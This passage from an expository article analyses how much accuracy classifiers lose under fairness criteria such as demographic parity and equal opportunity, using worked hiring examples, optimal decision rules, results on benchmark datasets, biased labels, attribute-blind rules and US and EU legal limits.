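In one experiment, an ordinary neural network misclassified about 15.7% of people, and its rates of positive decisions for men and women differed by 18.9 points. The researchers then trained it against a second network that predicted each person's sex from the first one's internal features. With a fairly strong penalty for revealing sex, the difference in rates shrank to 3.2 points, while the error rose by only 0.9 points, to 16.6%. With a penalty ten times as strong, the error rose to 20.1% and the difference in rates was still 2.8 points. The extra 3.5 points of error reduced the difference by only 0.4 points, so they were caused by the training method, not the base rates.

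### When outcomes are uncertain

Real employers have to estimate who is qualified. Suppose the same 1,000 people take an aptitude test that sorts them into three bands. The employer still knows everyone's group.

| Chance of being qualified | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 250 | 100 |
| 40% | 250 | 100 |
| 10% | 0 | 300 |

The base rates are still 60% and 30%. The most accurate rule accepts everyone in the top band, which is 50% of the advantaged group and 20% of the disadvantaged group. It makes 240 mistakes on average, so its accuracy is 76%.

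To reach parity, the employer should change the decisions it is least sure about. Accepting a disadvantaged applicant from the middle band raises the chance of a mistake from 40% to 60%, which adds 0.2 mistakes on average. Accepting all 100 of them adds 20 mistakes and brings the group's acceptance rate to 40%. The remaining step that adds the fewest mistakes is to reject 50 advantaged applicants from the top band, which adds 0.6 mistakes each, or 30 in all. This brings the advantaged group's acceptance rate to 40% as well, for a total of 50 added mistakes, or 5 percentage points of accuracy.

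| | Accuracy without a requirement | Price of demographic parity | Price of a ratio of 0.8 | Price of equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer who knows every outcome | 100% | 15 points | 9 points | 0 points |
| Employer who knows the test bands | 76% | 5 points | 2 points | 1 point |

The less informed employer loses less accuracy under parity because it was less accurate to begin with. Equal opportunity, however, now reduces its accuracy too. The top band contains two-thirds of the qualified advantaged applicants but only 80 of the 150 qualified disadvantaged ones, so the employer has to accept 50 people from the disadvantaged group's middle band to accept the same share of qualified applicants from both groups.

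Parity can also reduce accuracy when the base rates are equal, if the records are less informative about one group. Suppose each group has 500 applicants, 40% of them qualified, and the employer can identify the qualified people in the advantaged group but knows nothing about individuals in the other. The most accurate rule accepts 200 advantaged applicants and no disadvantaged ones, because each disadvantaged applicant is more likely than not to be unqualified. The most accurate way to reach parity is to also accept 200 disadvantaged applicants at random, of whom about 80 are qualified and 120 are not. That adds about 40 mistakes, which lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points.

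### The best rule under a fairness requirement

Menon and Williamson found the most accurate rule for any such situation. It depends on two probabilities for a person with features x:

η(x) = P(Y = 1 | x), the chance that the true outcome is positive

η̄(x) = P(A = 1 | x), the chance that the person belongs to the advantaged group

The rule accepts the person if

η(x) − c − λ·(η̄(x) − c̄) > 0

Here c is the weight given to wrongly accepting someone, and 1 − c is the weight given to wrongly rejecting someone. Setting c to 1/2 weights both mistakes equally, as accuracy does. When the decisions are used to predict people's groups, c̄ is the corresponding weight. For demographic parity, c̄ is the advantaged group's share of the population.

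The remaining symbol, λ, sets how much fairness counts relative to accuracy. If λ is 0, the rule accepts everyone whose chance of a positive outcome is above c. If λ is positive, the threshold is higher for people who are probably advantaged and lower for people who are probably disadvantaged. With c and c̄ at 1/2 and λ at 0.4, an applicant who is 90% likely to be advantaged needs a chance above 66%, and one who is 10% likely to be advantaged needs a chance above 34%. A negative λ shifts the thresholds the other way.

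The rule follows from a comparison of costs. An unfair rule is a good predictor of the group, so Menon and Williamson score a rule by its error in predicting Y minus λ times its error in predicting A. Accepting a person instead of rejecting them changes the expected cost for Y by

c·(1 − η) − (1 − c)·η = c − η

and, by the same steps, the expected cost for A by c̄ − η̄. Accepting therefore improves the score exactly when (c − η) − λ(c̄ − η̄) is negative, which is the rule above.

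If A is an input or X reveals it completely, η̄ is always 0 or 1, and the rule reduces to one threshold for each group. For the employer with the aptitude test, λ is 0.6 at parity, and the thresholds are 80% for advantaged applicants and 20% for disadvantaged ones. The 250 advantaged applicants in the top band lie exactly on their threshold, where the rule allows either decision, so the employer accepts 200 of them to make the rates equal.

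For equal opportunity, the correction multiplies η instead of being subtracted from it, and the chance of being advantaged is calculated only among people with a positive outcome. The correction therefore hardly affects people who are very unlikely to have a positive outcome, as expected for a criterion that ignores everyone with Y = 0.

A program can estimate η and η̄ separately and then combine them, so changing λ requires no new training. Khurana, Ravichandran and colleagues proved in *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms* (2021) that this procedure approaches the best possible compromise as the training data grow, if both probability estimates also become accurate.

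### The fairness frontier

If f_τ is the best rule with a fairness of at least τ, and f₀ the best rule without a requirement, the *fairness frontier* is

F(τ) = error of f_τ − error of f₀

F never falls as τ rises, because a stricter requirement rules out more classifiers. Menon and Williamson also proved that the curve is convex if fairness is measured by the error in predicting A, so each equal step toward fairness loses at least as much accuracy as the one before. The employer with the aptitude test loses 2 points of accuracy by closing the first 20 points of the gap in acceptance rates and 3 more by closing the last 10.

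Their Proposition 8 gives the amount of fairness that costs nothing, which is whatever the most accurate rule already has. They split it into two parts:

error of the most accurate rule as a guess at A = smallest possible error in guessing A + disalignment

The smallest possible error in predicting a person's group from their features X is large when the groups overlap in X, and zero when X separates them completely. *Disalignment* measures how often one of η and η̄ is high while the other is low, as for a disadvantaged person who is probably qualified. It gives such a person more weight when their group is easier to predict.

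With equal groups, the sum is the balanced error rate, and demographic parity requires it to be 0.5. The employer who knows only who is qualified can guess the group with, at best, an error of 0.35. The most accurate rule is also the best guess at the group, so disalignment is 0 and the sum is 0.35. If first names reveal the group, the smallest possible error drops to 0. But 200 unqualified advantaged applicants and 150 qualified disadvantaged applicants then count fully as disaligned, so disalignment rises to 0.35 and the sum stays the same.

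Their Proposition 9 gives the price of going beyond this free amount. When the best fair rule doesn't need to decide any cases at random, the price is

F(τ) = average of |η(x) − c| over all people, counting only those whose decision changes

The accuracy lost therefore depends on how many decisions have to change and how certain those decisions were. With c = 1/2, doubling the result gives the loss of accuracy. In the aptitude test example, where some decisions are random, the same calculation gives 100 changes that add 0.2 mistakes each and 50 that add 0.6 each, which total the 50 extra mistakes.

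Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, define the price of fairness in the same way but set a lower and an upper limit on each group's rate. They obtained the formula with the factor of two already included:

price = 2 × average of |η(x) − 1/2|, counting only those whose decision changes

The result extends to more than two groups, several protected attributes and several criteria at once, including *predictive parity*, which requires positive decisions to be correct equally often in every group. No accuracy is lost if the fairness correction always favors the decision the classifier would have made anyway.

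### Three cases with a perfectly predictable attribute

Suppose that applicants belong to two equally large groups, first names reveal every applicant's group, and the employer knows every outcome. The protected attribute A is then perfectly predictable, which supposedly makes fair classification infeasible.

| Base rates (advantaged, disadvantaged) | How Y relates to A | Price of demographic parity |
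|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45% | independent | 0 points |
| 60%, 30% | partly related | 15 points |
| 100%, 0% | identical | 50 points |

When Y is independent of A, the most accurate rule already satisfies parity. When Y and A are identical, a perfectly accurate rule accepts everyone in one group and no one in the other. If the groups are the same size, any classifier that accepts both at the same rate is then wrong on half of all decisions, which is no better than making the same decision for everyone. The accuracy loss can never exceed 50 percentage points, because accepting everyone and rejecting everyone both satisfy parity, and the better of the two is right at least half the time.

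Menon and Williamson use an example that moves gradually between such extremes. A single feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The outcome is positive if x is above 0, and the person is in the advantaged group if x is above some number t. For any t, x reveals A perfectly. At t = 0, A and Y coincide and parity lowers accuracy by 50 points. At t = 0.5, the advantaged group makes up a quarter of the population and has a base rate of 100%, compared with one-third in the other group. The loss is then 0.25 × 0.67, or about 17 points. In a second version, η rises smoothly with x, so people near 0 are uncertain cases. The frontier then bends, because the first decisions to change reduce accuracy only slightly.

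High predictability therefore doesn't establish that fairness greatly reduces accuracy. It may even reduce the accuracy lost to parity when an employer isn't allowed to ask about the group, because the employer can infer from names whose threshold to change. Low predictability is more informative, because it keeps every rule based on X alone close to parity, including the most accurate one, so getting close to parity requires no loss of accuracy. Between these extremes, the loss depends on how A is related to Y, which predictability doesn't measure.

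Smola and Smola (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Pokémon Theorem* about methods that try to remove information about the group from the features. They derive the frontier between fairness and the information the features retain about the outcome. The more the groups' base rates differ, the more fairness these methods must give up to retain the same amount of information.

### Estimates on real data

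Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, measured how much accuracy is lost to fairness on the COMPAS criminal records and on ACSIncome, a newer US census dataset on income. They trained a neural network on each dataset, adjusted its decisions in several ways, and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. The decision rules could use the protected attribute, which had two values in COMPAS and five in ACSIncome. The *gap* in the table is the largest difference between any two groups' rates of positive decisions.

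| | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gap | ACSIncome accuracy | ACSIncome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 68% | 28 points | 79% | 25 points |
| Existing method for demographic parity | 67% | 6 points | 78% | 6 points |
| Best result under four criteria at once | 62% | 4 points | 69% | 5 points |

Nearly all of the gap disappeared, while accuracy fell by about one point. This agrees with the 2019 result on Adult and with the small losses that Celis and colleagues reported in 2018 on Adult, COMPAS and the German credit data.

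The loss of accuracy is much larger in the last row, where demographic parity, equal opportunity, equal false-positive rates and predictive parity must each hold to within 5 points. The loss is 6 points on COMPAS and 10 on ACSIncome, and most of it comes from combining criteria that conflict when base rates differ. Jiang and Dobriban calculated it using the true outcomes in the test data, so no practical way of adjusting the same network's decisions could be expected to do better. Requiring all four criteria may therefore greatly reduce accuracy on a dataset where requiring only one would not.

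These figures depend on a particular neural network, and a better one might have a different frontier. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the frontier set by the data rather than by a particular model. Their method doesn't need the features, only each person's group and a *soft label*, the probability η that the outcome is positive. It applies a separate threshold to each group, calculates the expected error and unfairness, and searches for the λ that gives the desired level of fairness. For demographic parity, the shift in a group's threshold is inversely proportional to the group's size, so the smaller group's threshold moves further.

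Sharma and colleagues tried this on artificial data, on photographs labeled by many people, and on the Adult dataset. Their estimated error was below that of almost every fair-classification method they compared it with. Several methods fell short of the best accuracy even without a fairness requirement, so part of the accuracy loss that people attribute to fairness comes from shortcomings in the methods. On Adult, however, the soft labels came from a simple statistical model, so the estimated frontier is only as good as that model's probabilities.

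The one exception was a method from *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024), which gave even lower errors for demographic parity. Sharma and colleagues argue that the method calculates a limit that classifiers may be unable to reach, so the distance from it overstates how much a classifier could improve. In the 2024 paper's tests, two widely used fair classifiers also fell well short of this limit.

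Small datasets make any such curve less certain. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) puts confidence intervals around the frontier and argues against imposing one fairness standard on all datasets. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) derive how far from the true frontier a designer with limited data may end up, and show that the lack of data affects the groups unequally. On a dataset as small as TAE, a measured accuracy loss of a few points could easily be due to chance.

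### Accuracy on biased labels

All these estimates of lost accuracy assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) objects that past unfairness often shaped the records. If a label is wrong, a decision that contradicts it may be right but still counts as an error, so the apparent loss of accuracy may only be a loss of agreement with past unfairness.

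A variation on the employer's example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 60% of *both* groups are truly qualified, and the features show who they are. But past evaluators marked 200 of the 300 qualified disadvantaged people as unqualified, so only 100 are labeled qualified. A program trained on these labels gives each of the 300 a one-in-three chance of being qualified and rejects them all. It appears 90% accurate because the records show only 100 mistakes, but it actually makes 300 and is 70% accurate.

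If demographic parity is now required, accepting those 300 people loses the least measured accuracy, because their recorded chances are the best in the disadvantaged group. Measured accuracy drops 10 points to 80%, since 200 of them have negative labels, but every decision is now correct, so true accuracy has risen by 30 points.

*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) proves that for any biased dataset there are ideal distributions on which the same classifier is both optimally fair and optimally accurate, even though it shows a trade-off on the biased data. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) describes kinds of bias under which training with a fairness constraint finds the truly best classifier. The proof of this recovery in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) assumes that the truly best classifier satisfies equal opportunity and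 that no one is a borderline case.

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) tested the objection in *ABCFair* using a dataset of 856 school students that contains both the students' actual results and human predictions of them. They trained classifiers on the human predictions, which they assumed to be more biased. Fairer methods looked less accurate when evaluated against those predictions, but fairness and accuracy improved together when the evaluation used the actual results. They caution that such datasets are rare and often small.

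An ideal distribution can exist without being the real one. If the true base rate in the employer's disadvantaged group were 45%, and the records showed 30%, an employer who knew the truth would still lose 7.5 points of accuracy under parity, half the measured loss. *How to be fair?* (2024) derives conditions that a dataset must meet if it came from a world with equal base rates and biased labeling. One of its two example datasets could have come from such a world, and the other is unlikely to have. The objection is also weaker for survival on the *Titanic* than for the teaching evaluations in TAE.

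Biased labels can also hide a real disparity. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested programs that outline objects in pictures, after deliberately corrupting some of the training outlines. On a set of celebrity photographs, when corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups measured against the corrupted outlines fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the gap measured against the correct outlines grew from 5.5 to 17.0. The corruption therefore made the gap look too large at 50% and too small at 75%. Similarly, records that conceal a real difference in base rates would make the accuracy lost to parity look smaller than it is.

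Missing labels cause a related problem. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it gives them loans. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops methods for drawing conclusions about the frontier in such cases.

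## Whether the decision rule may use the protected attribute

In most of the examples so far, the employer knew which group each applicant belonged to. Real employers and lenders often lack this information or are not allowed to use it in decisions. An *attribute-aware* rule uses A as an input to each decision, while an *attribute-blind* rule uses only X. Designers may still use past applicants' groups to train a blind rule. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) calls such methods disparate learning processes.

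A decision rule that uses the protected attribute A can reach demographic parity just by applying a separate threshold to each group. A rule that uses only the other features X can approximate this more closely the better X predicts A. A strong proxy for A can therefore reduce the accuracy lost in reaching parity without using A.

### Why an aware rule does at least as well

Lipton and colleagues proved that no blind rule can be more accurate than the best aware rule with the same acceptance rates. When each group's acceptance rate is fixed, the most accurate rule accepts the people in each group with the highest chance of a positive outcome. Any other rule with the same rates replaces some of these people with others from their group whose chance is no higher, so it can't be more accurate.

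Blindness can also reduce accuracy when there is no fairness requirement, because the same feature may predict the outcome differently in different groups. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, imagine a technology company that predicts job performance from the number of elective computer science courses an applicant took. Minority students took fewer because they felt alienated in those classes, so the number predicts their performance poorly. A blind model gives the courses the same weight for everyone and fails to identify strong minority applicants. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) describes a lending example in which ignoring A leaves both groups and the bank worse off, because the bank can no longer tell good borrowers from bad ones.

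### An employer who sees only qualifications

Suppose the advantaged group in the running example is men, 60% of whom are qualified, and the disadvantaged group is women, 30% of whom are qualified. If the records show nothing except who is qualified, sex is only weakly predictable from them, with a balanced error rate of 0.35.

A blind rule can't distinguish between two qualified applicants, or between two unqualified ones. Let u be the share of qualified applicants it accepts, by lot if necessary, and v the share of unqualified ones. The acceptance rates are

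men: 0.6u + 0.4v

women: 0.3u + 0.7v

Parity makes these equal, which gives 0.3u = 0.3v, and so u = v. The employer must accept qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate, and its perfect knowledge of who is qualified becomes worthless. If the common rate is s, the error rate is

0.45(1 − s) + 0.55s = 0.45 + 0.1s

The error is lowest at s = 0, where the employer rejects everyone and is wrong about 45% of them. If the records also revealed sex, the error would be only 15%, the same as for the employer who knew every applicant's group.

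A disparate impact ratio of 0.8 is less demanding:

0.3u + 0.7v ≥ 0.8(0.6u + 0.4v)

0.38v ≥ 0.18u, which means v ≥ (9/19)u

The best choice is to accept every qualified applicant (u = 1) and 9/19 (about 47%) of the unqualified ones. The error rate is then 0.55 × 9/19, or about 26%, compared with 9% if the records reveal sex.

The reversal depends on the fairness criterion, since the blind employer still loses no accuracy under equal opportunity or equalized odds. Parity reduces accuracy so much here because the records contain no information about sex among people with the same outcome.

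### Adding a proxy

Now suppose the records also show whether an applicant has long or short hair, which is irrelevant to the job. Hair length matches sex (long for women, short for men) for the same share of women and men, and that share is the same among qualified and unqualified applicants. The table shows the lowest error a blind rule can achieve.

| Share whose hair length matches their sex | Balanced error rate in predicting sex | Error under parity | Error with a ratio of 0.8 |
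|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 45% | 26% |
| 60% | 0.35 | 31% | 18% |
| 70% | 0.30 | 23% | 14% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 19% | 12% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 17% | 10% |
| 100% | 0 | 15% | 9% |

In the 80% row, for example, an employer who accepted only qualified applicants would accept 300 men and 150 women, a gap of 150. To close it with the fewest mistakes, the employer rejects some of the 270 qualified applicants with short hair, of whom 240 are men and 30 are women. Each rejection closes the gap by (240 − 30)/270, or 7/9 of a person on average, so the employer needs about 193 rejections. An employer who knew each applicant's sex would need 150. The other 43 mistakes result from guessing sex from hair length. About 21 of the 193 rejected applicants are women who would have been accepted without the fairness requirement.

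From the first row to the second, the error under parity falls by 14 points while the balanced error rate stays the same. At 60%, hair length is too weak a clue to change the best guess at anyone's sex, which is still based on qualification, but it shifts the probabilities enough for the employer to use. The balanced error rate can therefore fail to reflect what X reveals about A among people with the same outcome, which is the information a blind rule depends on.

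Still, a blind rule doesn't always lose less accuracy by satisfying parity when sex is more predictable, because it loses none if X reveals nothing about sex. But such records couldn't identify the qualified applicants without error, since qualification is itself correlated with sex. Parity reduces a blind rule's accuracy in the intermediate case, where X predicts sex only because it predicts qualification.

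### The best blind rule and its side effects

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, describe the most accurate blind rule under demographic parity. It accepts a person with features x if

η(x) ≥ c + κ·Δ(x)

As before, η(x) is the chance of a positive outcome and c the ordinary threshold. Δ(x) is proportional to

P(A = 1 | x)/p₁ − P(A = 0 | x)/p₀

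where p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares of the population. Δ(x) is zero for people whose features carry no information about their group, positive for those who seem advantaged and negative for those who seem disadvantaged. The number κ is whatever makes the acceptance rates equal. Since Δ(x) is proportional to P(A = 1 | x) − p₁, this is the rule of Menon and Williamson in other notation.

If X reveals A, this again reduces to one threshold per group, c + κ/p₁ for the advantaged group and c − κ/p₀ for the disadvantaged group. The aware rule is therefore a special case of the blind rule. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) derives the same relationship for training losses. With several protected attributes, a weighted sum of group probabilities shifts the threshold, according to *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025).

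If X reveals A only partly, two women with the same chance of being qualified can face different thresholds because one of them has features more common among men. Divol and Gaucher call a rule envy-free within groups if it never rejects one member of a group whom the ordinary rule would accept while accepting another whom the ordinary rule would reject. They proved that when nobody's features determine their group with certainty, the best blind rule creates envy unless the correction only adds acceptances or only removes them.

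The hair-length table contains both situations, although the example breaks ties by lot and the proof assumes that ties are negligible. At 80%, the employer only rejects people it would otherwise have accepted, so it accepts no unqualified applicants. At 60%, rejecting every qualified applicant with short hair is not enough, and the employer must also accept some unqualified applicants with long hair. It turns away 60 qualified women with short hair while accepting about 48 unqualified women with long hair, which gives the 60 good reason for envy.

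A related result applies to scores, such as predicted salaries, rather than yes-or-no decisions. If the original scores violate parity and nobody's features determine their group, no blind score can satisfy parity and preserve the original order within each group. Suppose one did. Matching ranks within each group would then convert the fair scores back to the original ones. Every combination of features occurs in both groups, so the same conversion would apply to both. But the fair scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the original scores would too, which contradicts the assumption that they violate parity.

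Blind rules can accept a candidate they previously rejected when the employer becomes stricter. Suppose the acceptance rates are equal at a threshold of 0.5, so κ is 0 and a woman with a 45% chance of being qualified is rejected. At a threshold of 0.6, the rates may differ, and the correction needed to equalize them may lower her personal threshold to 40%, so she is accepted. Divol and Gaucher show that this can happen under blind rules but not when X reveals A.

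### Evidence from experiments

In 2017, Lipton and colleagues used hair length to demonstrate the problem. They simulated 2,000 job applicants whose past hiring had depended only on work experience. Men averaged about 11 years of experience and women about 5. A blind method trained for parity nearly equalized the hiring rates by favoring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short.

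They also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a US master's program in computer science. Men and women had almost the same admission rates, so the researchers created a disparity by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. The other features predicted sex only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. An ordinary model had a disparate impact ratio of 0.714, and the blind method could raise it only to 0.776. Group thresholds reached 0.783 with the same accuracy, and almost 1 with a further loss of less than one point of accuracy. Of the 43 applicants whom the blind method newly rejected, 5 were women.

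On five public datasets, they compared the ratios that the blind method and group thresholds achieved at the same accuracy.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Ordinary model | Blind method | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census income, sex | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Bank marketing, marital status | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Credit card default, sex | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Employee turnover, marital status | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
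| Customer turnover, marital status | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Other blind rules may do better than these results suggest. The blind method used an approximation that is easier to compute than the exact criterion, and on the credit data the method lowered both the ratio and the accuracy. The Adult result is especially likely to come from the method rather than from blindness, because relationship status reveals the sex of husbands and wives. A better blind rule should therefore come much closer to the group thresholds.

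With limited data, a blind rule also has the problem of estimating group probabilities. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, calculated this "cost of group-blindness" for equal opportunity. The strength of an aware rule's correction stays below a fixed limit, however small the permitted gap between the groups. For a blind rule, the correction's strength can grow in inverse proportion to the permitted gap, so halving the gap may double the strength. A stronger correction also magnifies errors in the estimated group probabilities. If the requirement is too strict for the amount of data, a blind rule may be unable to make useful predictions.

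In one of their simulations, a blind rule was trained on 1,000 cases and adjusted for fairness on another 1,000. With a permitted gap of 20 points, the trained rule had an error of 25.3%, compared with 21.7% for the best possible blind rule. With a permitted gap of 8 points, the errors were 31.2% and 26.3%. Two competing methods had errors of only 27% to 28% at 8 points, but in one run out of 20 the actual gap was at least about 16 points for one method and about 20 for the other.

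### Whether blindness is only nominal

Lipton and colleagues object that if A is some function g(X), every aware rule f(X, A) has a blind equivalent, f(X, g(X)), which makes the same decision about every person. They argue that the blind version should be no less suspect legally. Blind methods also give designers a reason to collect features that predict the group but have nothing to do with the outcome, such as hair length in the example.

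One argument for a blind rule is that it guarantees the same decision for a man and a woman with identical records, which group thresholds cannot do. But when X reveals sex completely, no man and woman have identical records, so the guarantee never applies. When X reveals sex only partly, a blind rule must reach parity by favoring features that are more common in one group. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives an example from computer science admissions, where a blind rule reaches parity by favoring applicants in subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning. This correction is meant to help women, but it puts women who apply to study machine learning at a disadvantage.

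Another reply is that the designers fix a blind rule before anyone applies, and nobody has to look up an applicant's race when deciding. Lipton and colleagues themselves compare this to designing a fair test in advance, which US law treats more favorably than discarding the results afterwards. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out its firefighters' exam results because of their racial distribution. Ho and Xiang note that the Court did not object to the test designer's earlier efforts to reduce bias, such as surveying extra minority firefighters about the job. That is a good reason for courts to distinguish the two kinds of rule, but it doesn't make the rules' decisions any different when X reveals the group.

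The objection is therefore right when A is fully predictable. Otherwise the difference is real, but it usually counts against the blind rule, which makes more mistakes and can harm members of the group it is meant to help. Group thresholds can ensure that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a positive decision because of the correction, but a blind rule can't guarantee this for those it mistakes for members of the advantaged group.

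### Legal limits

US law rarely allows explicit racial thresholds. Ho and Xiang concluded in 2020 that separate credit-score cutoffs by race would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and that the Civil Rights Act of 1991 outlaws adjusting employment test scores by race. The predictive power of A is not a defense. The Supreme Court ruled that a pension plan could not charge women more than men, even though women lived about five years longer on average. In 2023 it ended the use of race in college admissions. The clearest exception Ho and Xiang found was government contracting, where an agency with strong evidence that it had taken part in discrimination could use racial preferences to remedy it.

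They considered blind methods and proxies less risky but not safe, because a court may decide that a proxy merely stands in for race.

European Union (EU) law can restrict inferring A as much as recording it. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal traits such as ethnic origin, religion or health, except under strict conditions. It does not list sex or age. *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* (Papageorgiou, 2024) argues that Article 9 also covers surnames or postcodes used to infer ethnicity, and the resulting guesses even if they are wrong. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, permits processing Article 9 data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, but only where strictly necessary.

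EU law also limits the use of some attributes that Article 9 doesn't cover. Since December 2012, it has barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums because of their sex. *Protecting the Protected Group* cites a 2017 press report that the gap between men's and women's premiums eventually grew.

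## When no useful fair classifier exists

The blind employer, who saw only whether each applicant was qualified, could reach demographic parity only by accepting qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate. Fair classification is infeasible in this strict sense when no rule that meets the fairness criterion does better than the better of accepting everyone and rejecting everyone. Blindness caused the employer's problem, but the same problem can occur even when a rule uses every feature and the protected attribute.

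### Equal opportunity with uncertain outcomes

Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, proved this for equal opportunity. Earlier proofs had needed a second requirement, differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. Their result needs only outcomes that remain uncertain when all the features and the group are known. One of their examples, scaled up to 800 applicants and retold with a test score, looks like this:

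| | Low test score | High test score |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group | 300 people, 45% qualified | 100 people, 75% qualified |
| Advantaged group | 200 people, 75% qualified | 200 people, 80% qualified |

Of the applicants, 520 are qualified, so accepting everyone is right 65% of the time. The most accurate rule rejects the 300 disadvantaged applicants with low scores, because each is slightly more likely to be unqualified than qualified. This raises accuracy to 68.75%, but the rule accepts only 75 of the 210 qualified disadvantaged applicants (36%), compared with all 310 qualified advantaged applicants.

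Suppose the employer rejects only 100 of the 300. This prevents 10 mistakes on average and turns away 45 qualified people, 21% of those in the disadvantaged group. Equal opportunity then requires turning away 21% of the qualified advantaged applicants too, about 66 people. Rejecting 89 advantaged applicants with low scores does this with the fewest added mistakes, 44. Every such step adds more mistakes than it prevents, so the most accurate fair rule is to accept everyone.

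The general construction uses three kinds of people. The advantaged group is all of one kind, with a chance η₃ of being qualified, and the disadvantaged group has an unpromising part with a chance η₁ and a promising part with a chance η₂. Pinzón and colleagues proved that equal opportunity leaves nothing better than a constant decision if

- accepting everyone is more accurate than rejecting everyone,
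- η₁ is below 1/2, and η₂ and η₃ are above it,
- η₁ + η₃ is at least 1, and
- the number of qualified disadvantaged people is less than η₁ times the size of the advantaged group.

Rejecting the unpromising people is then the only change that improves accuracy, and the last two conditions ensure that the matching rejections in the advantaged group lower accuracy by more than this gains. In an example that their program generated at random, the advantaged group makes up 77% of the population. The best unrestricted classifier is about 87% accurate and the best fair one about 81%, the same as accepting everyone. Such cases exist for any set of features with at least two possible values.

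### The exact condition

These four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the 800 applicants don't fit them. The 2021 paper left a complete characterization to future work, and its journal version, *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2024), provides one. For rules that may use A, a short argument also gives an exact condition.

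Assume that accepting everyone is the better constant decision. Let w₀ and w₁ be the two groups' shares of all qualified people, and m₀ and m₁ the lowest chance of being qualified that anyone in each group has. Rejecting a person with chance η adds η − (1 − η) = 2η − 1 mistakes on average and turns away η qualified people. The number of added mistakes per qualified person turned away is therefore

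(2η − 1)/η = 2 − 1/η

This is smallest for the people with the lowest chance. Under equal opportunity, both groups must lose the same share r of their qualified people, so the added mistakes, per qualified person in the population, are at least

r·(2 − w₀/m₀ − w₁/m₁)

A useful fair rule exists exactly when the bracket is negative:

w₀/m₀ + w₁/m₁ > 2

For the 800 applicants, the sum is 0.40/0.45 + 0.60/0.75, or about 1.69, so no useful fair rule exists. If rejecting everyone is the better constant rule, the highest chances in each group replace the lowest, and the sum must be below 2.

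This also explains a simpler condition that Pinzón and colleagues proved. Equal opportunity and useful accuracy are compatible if each group contains some people whose chance is above 50% and some whose chance is below it. Both m₀ and m₁ are then below 1/2, so the sum exceeds 2. The employer with the aptitude test meets this condition, since both groups have people in the 80% and 40% bands. To meet it, the *Titanic* example would need some women whose other features made death more likely than survival, and some men whose features made survival more likely.

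### Noise, base rates and predictability

The impossibility holds only if individuals' outcomes remain uncertain given their features and group. If the features and group determine the outcome, a perfect classifier exists, and it satisfies equal opportunity whatever the base rates.

Equal opportunity can rule out every useful classifier even when the groups have the same base rate. Suppose there are two equally large groups, 65% of each group is qualified, and a test divides each group in half. In the disadvantaged group, 45% of the low scorers and 85% of the high scorers are qualified. In the advantaged group, the test is uninformative, so 65% of each half is qualified. The sum is 0.5/0.45 + 0.5/0.65, or about 1.88, which is below 2, so equal opportunity again leaves nothing better than accepting everyone, although an unrestricted rule would be right 67.5% of the time. Pinzón and colleagues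 ask whether data of this kind must already be unfair in some sense. If so, this example shows that the unfairness doesn't have to be a difference in base rates.

In the same example, the protected attribute A cannot be predicted from the test score at all. Adding first names to the records would make A perfectly predictable, but it would not change the result, because the rule already has access to A. The predictability of A therefore does not affect whether an attribute-aware rule can be useful under equal opportunity.

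Predictive power matters more than how predictable the protected attribute A is. If the other features X add no information about the outcome once A is known, they can't separate likely from unlikely cases within a group. Equal opportunity then forces the classifier to accept both groups at the same rate, so no useful fair classifier exists. The original claim comes closest to being literally true here, but the reason is that X contributes nothing beyond A. Even when A strongly predicts the outcome, a useful fair classifier can exist if X also separates likely from unlikely cases within each group.

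For demographic parity, the same reasoning gives a condition that uses the groups' shares of the population, p₀ and p₁. If accepting everyone is the better constant, a useful rule exists exactly when

p₀·m₀ + p₁·m₁ < 1/2

When the outcomes are fixed, a useful fair classifier exists unless everyone in a group that makes up at least half the population is qualified. Base rates of 60% and 30% are far below 100%, so the employer who knew every outcome could still reach 85% accuracy under parity.

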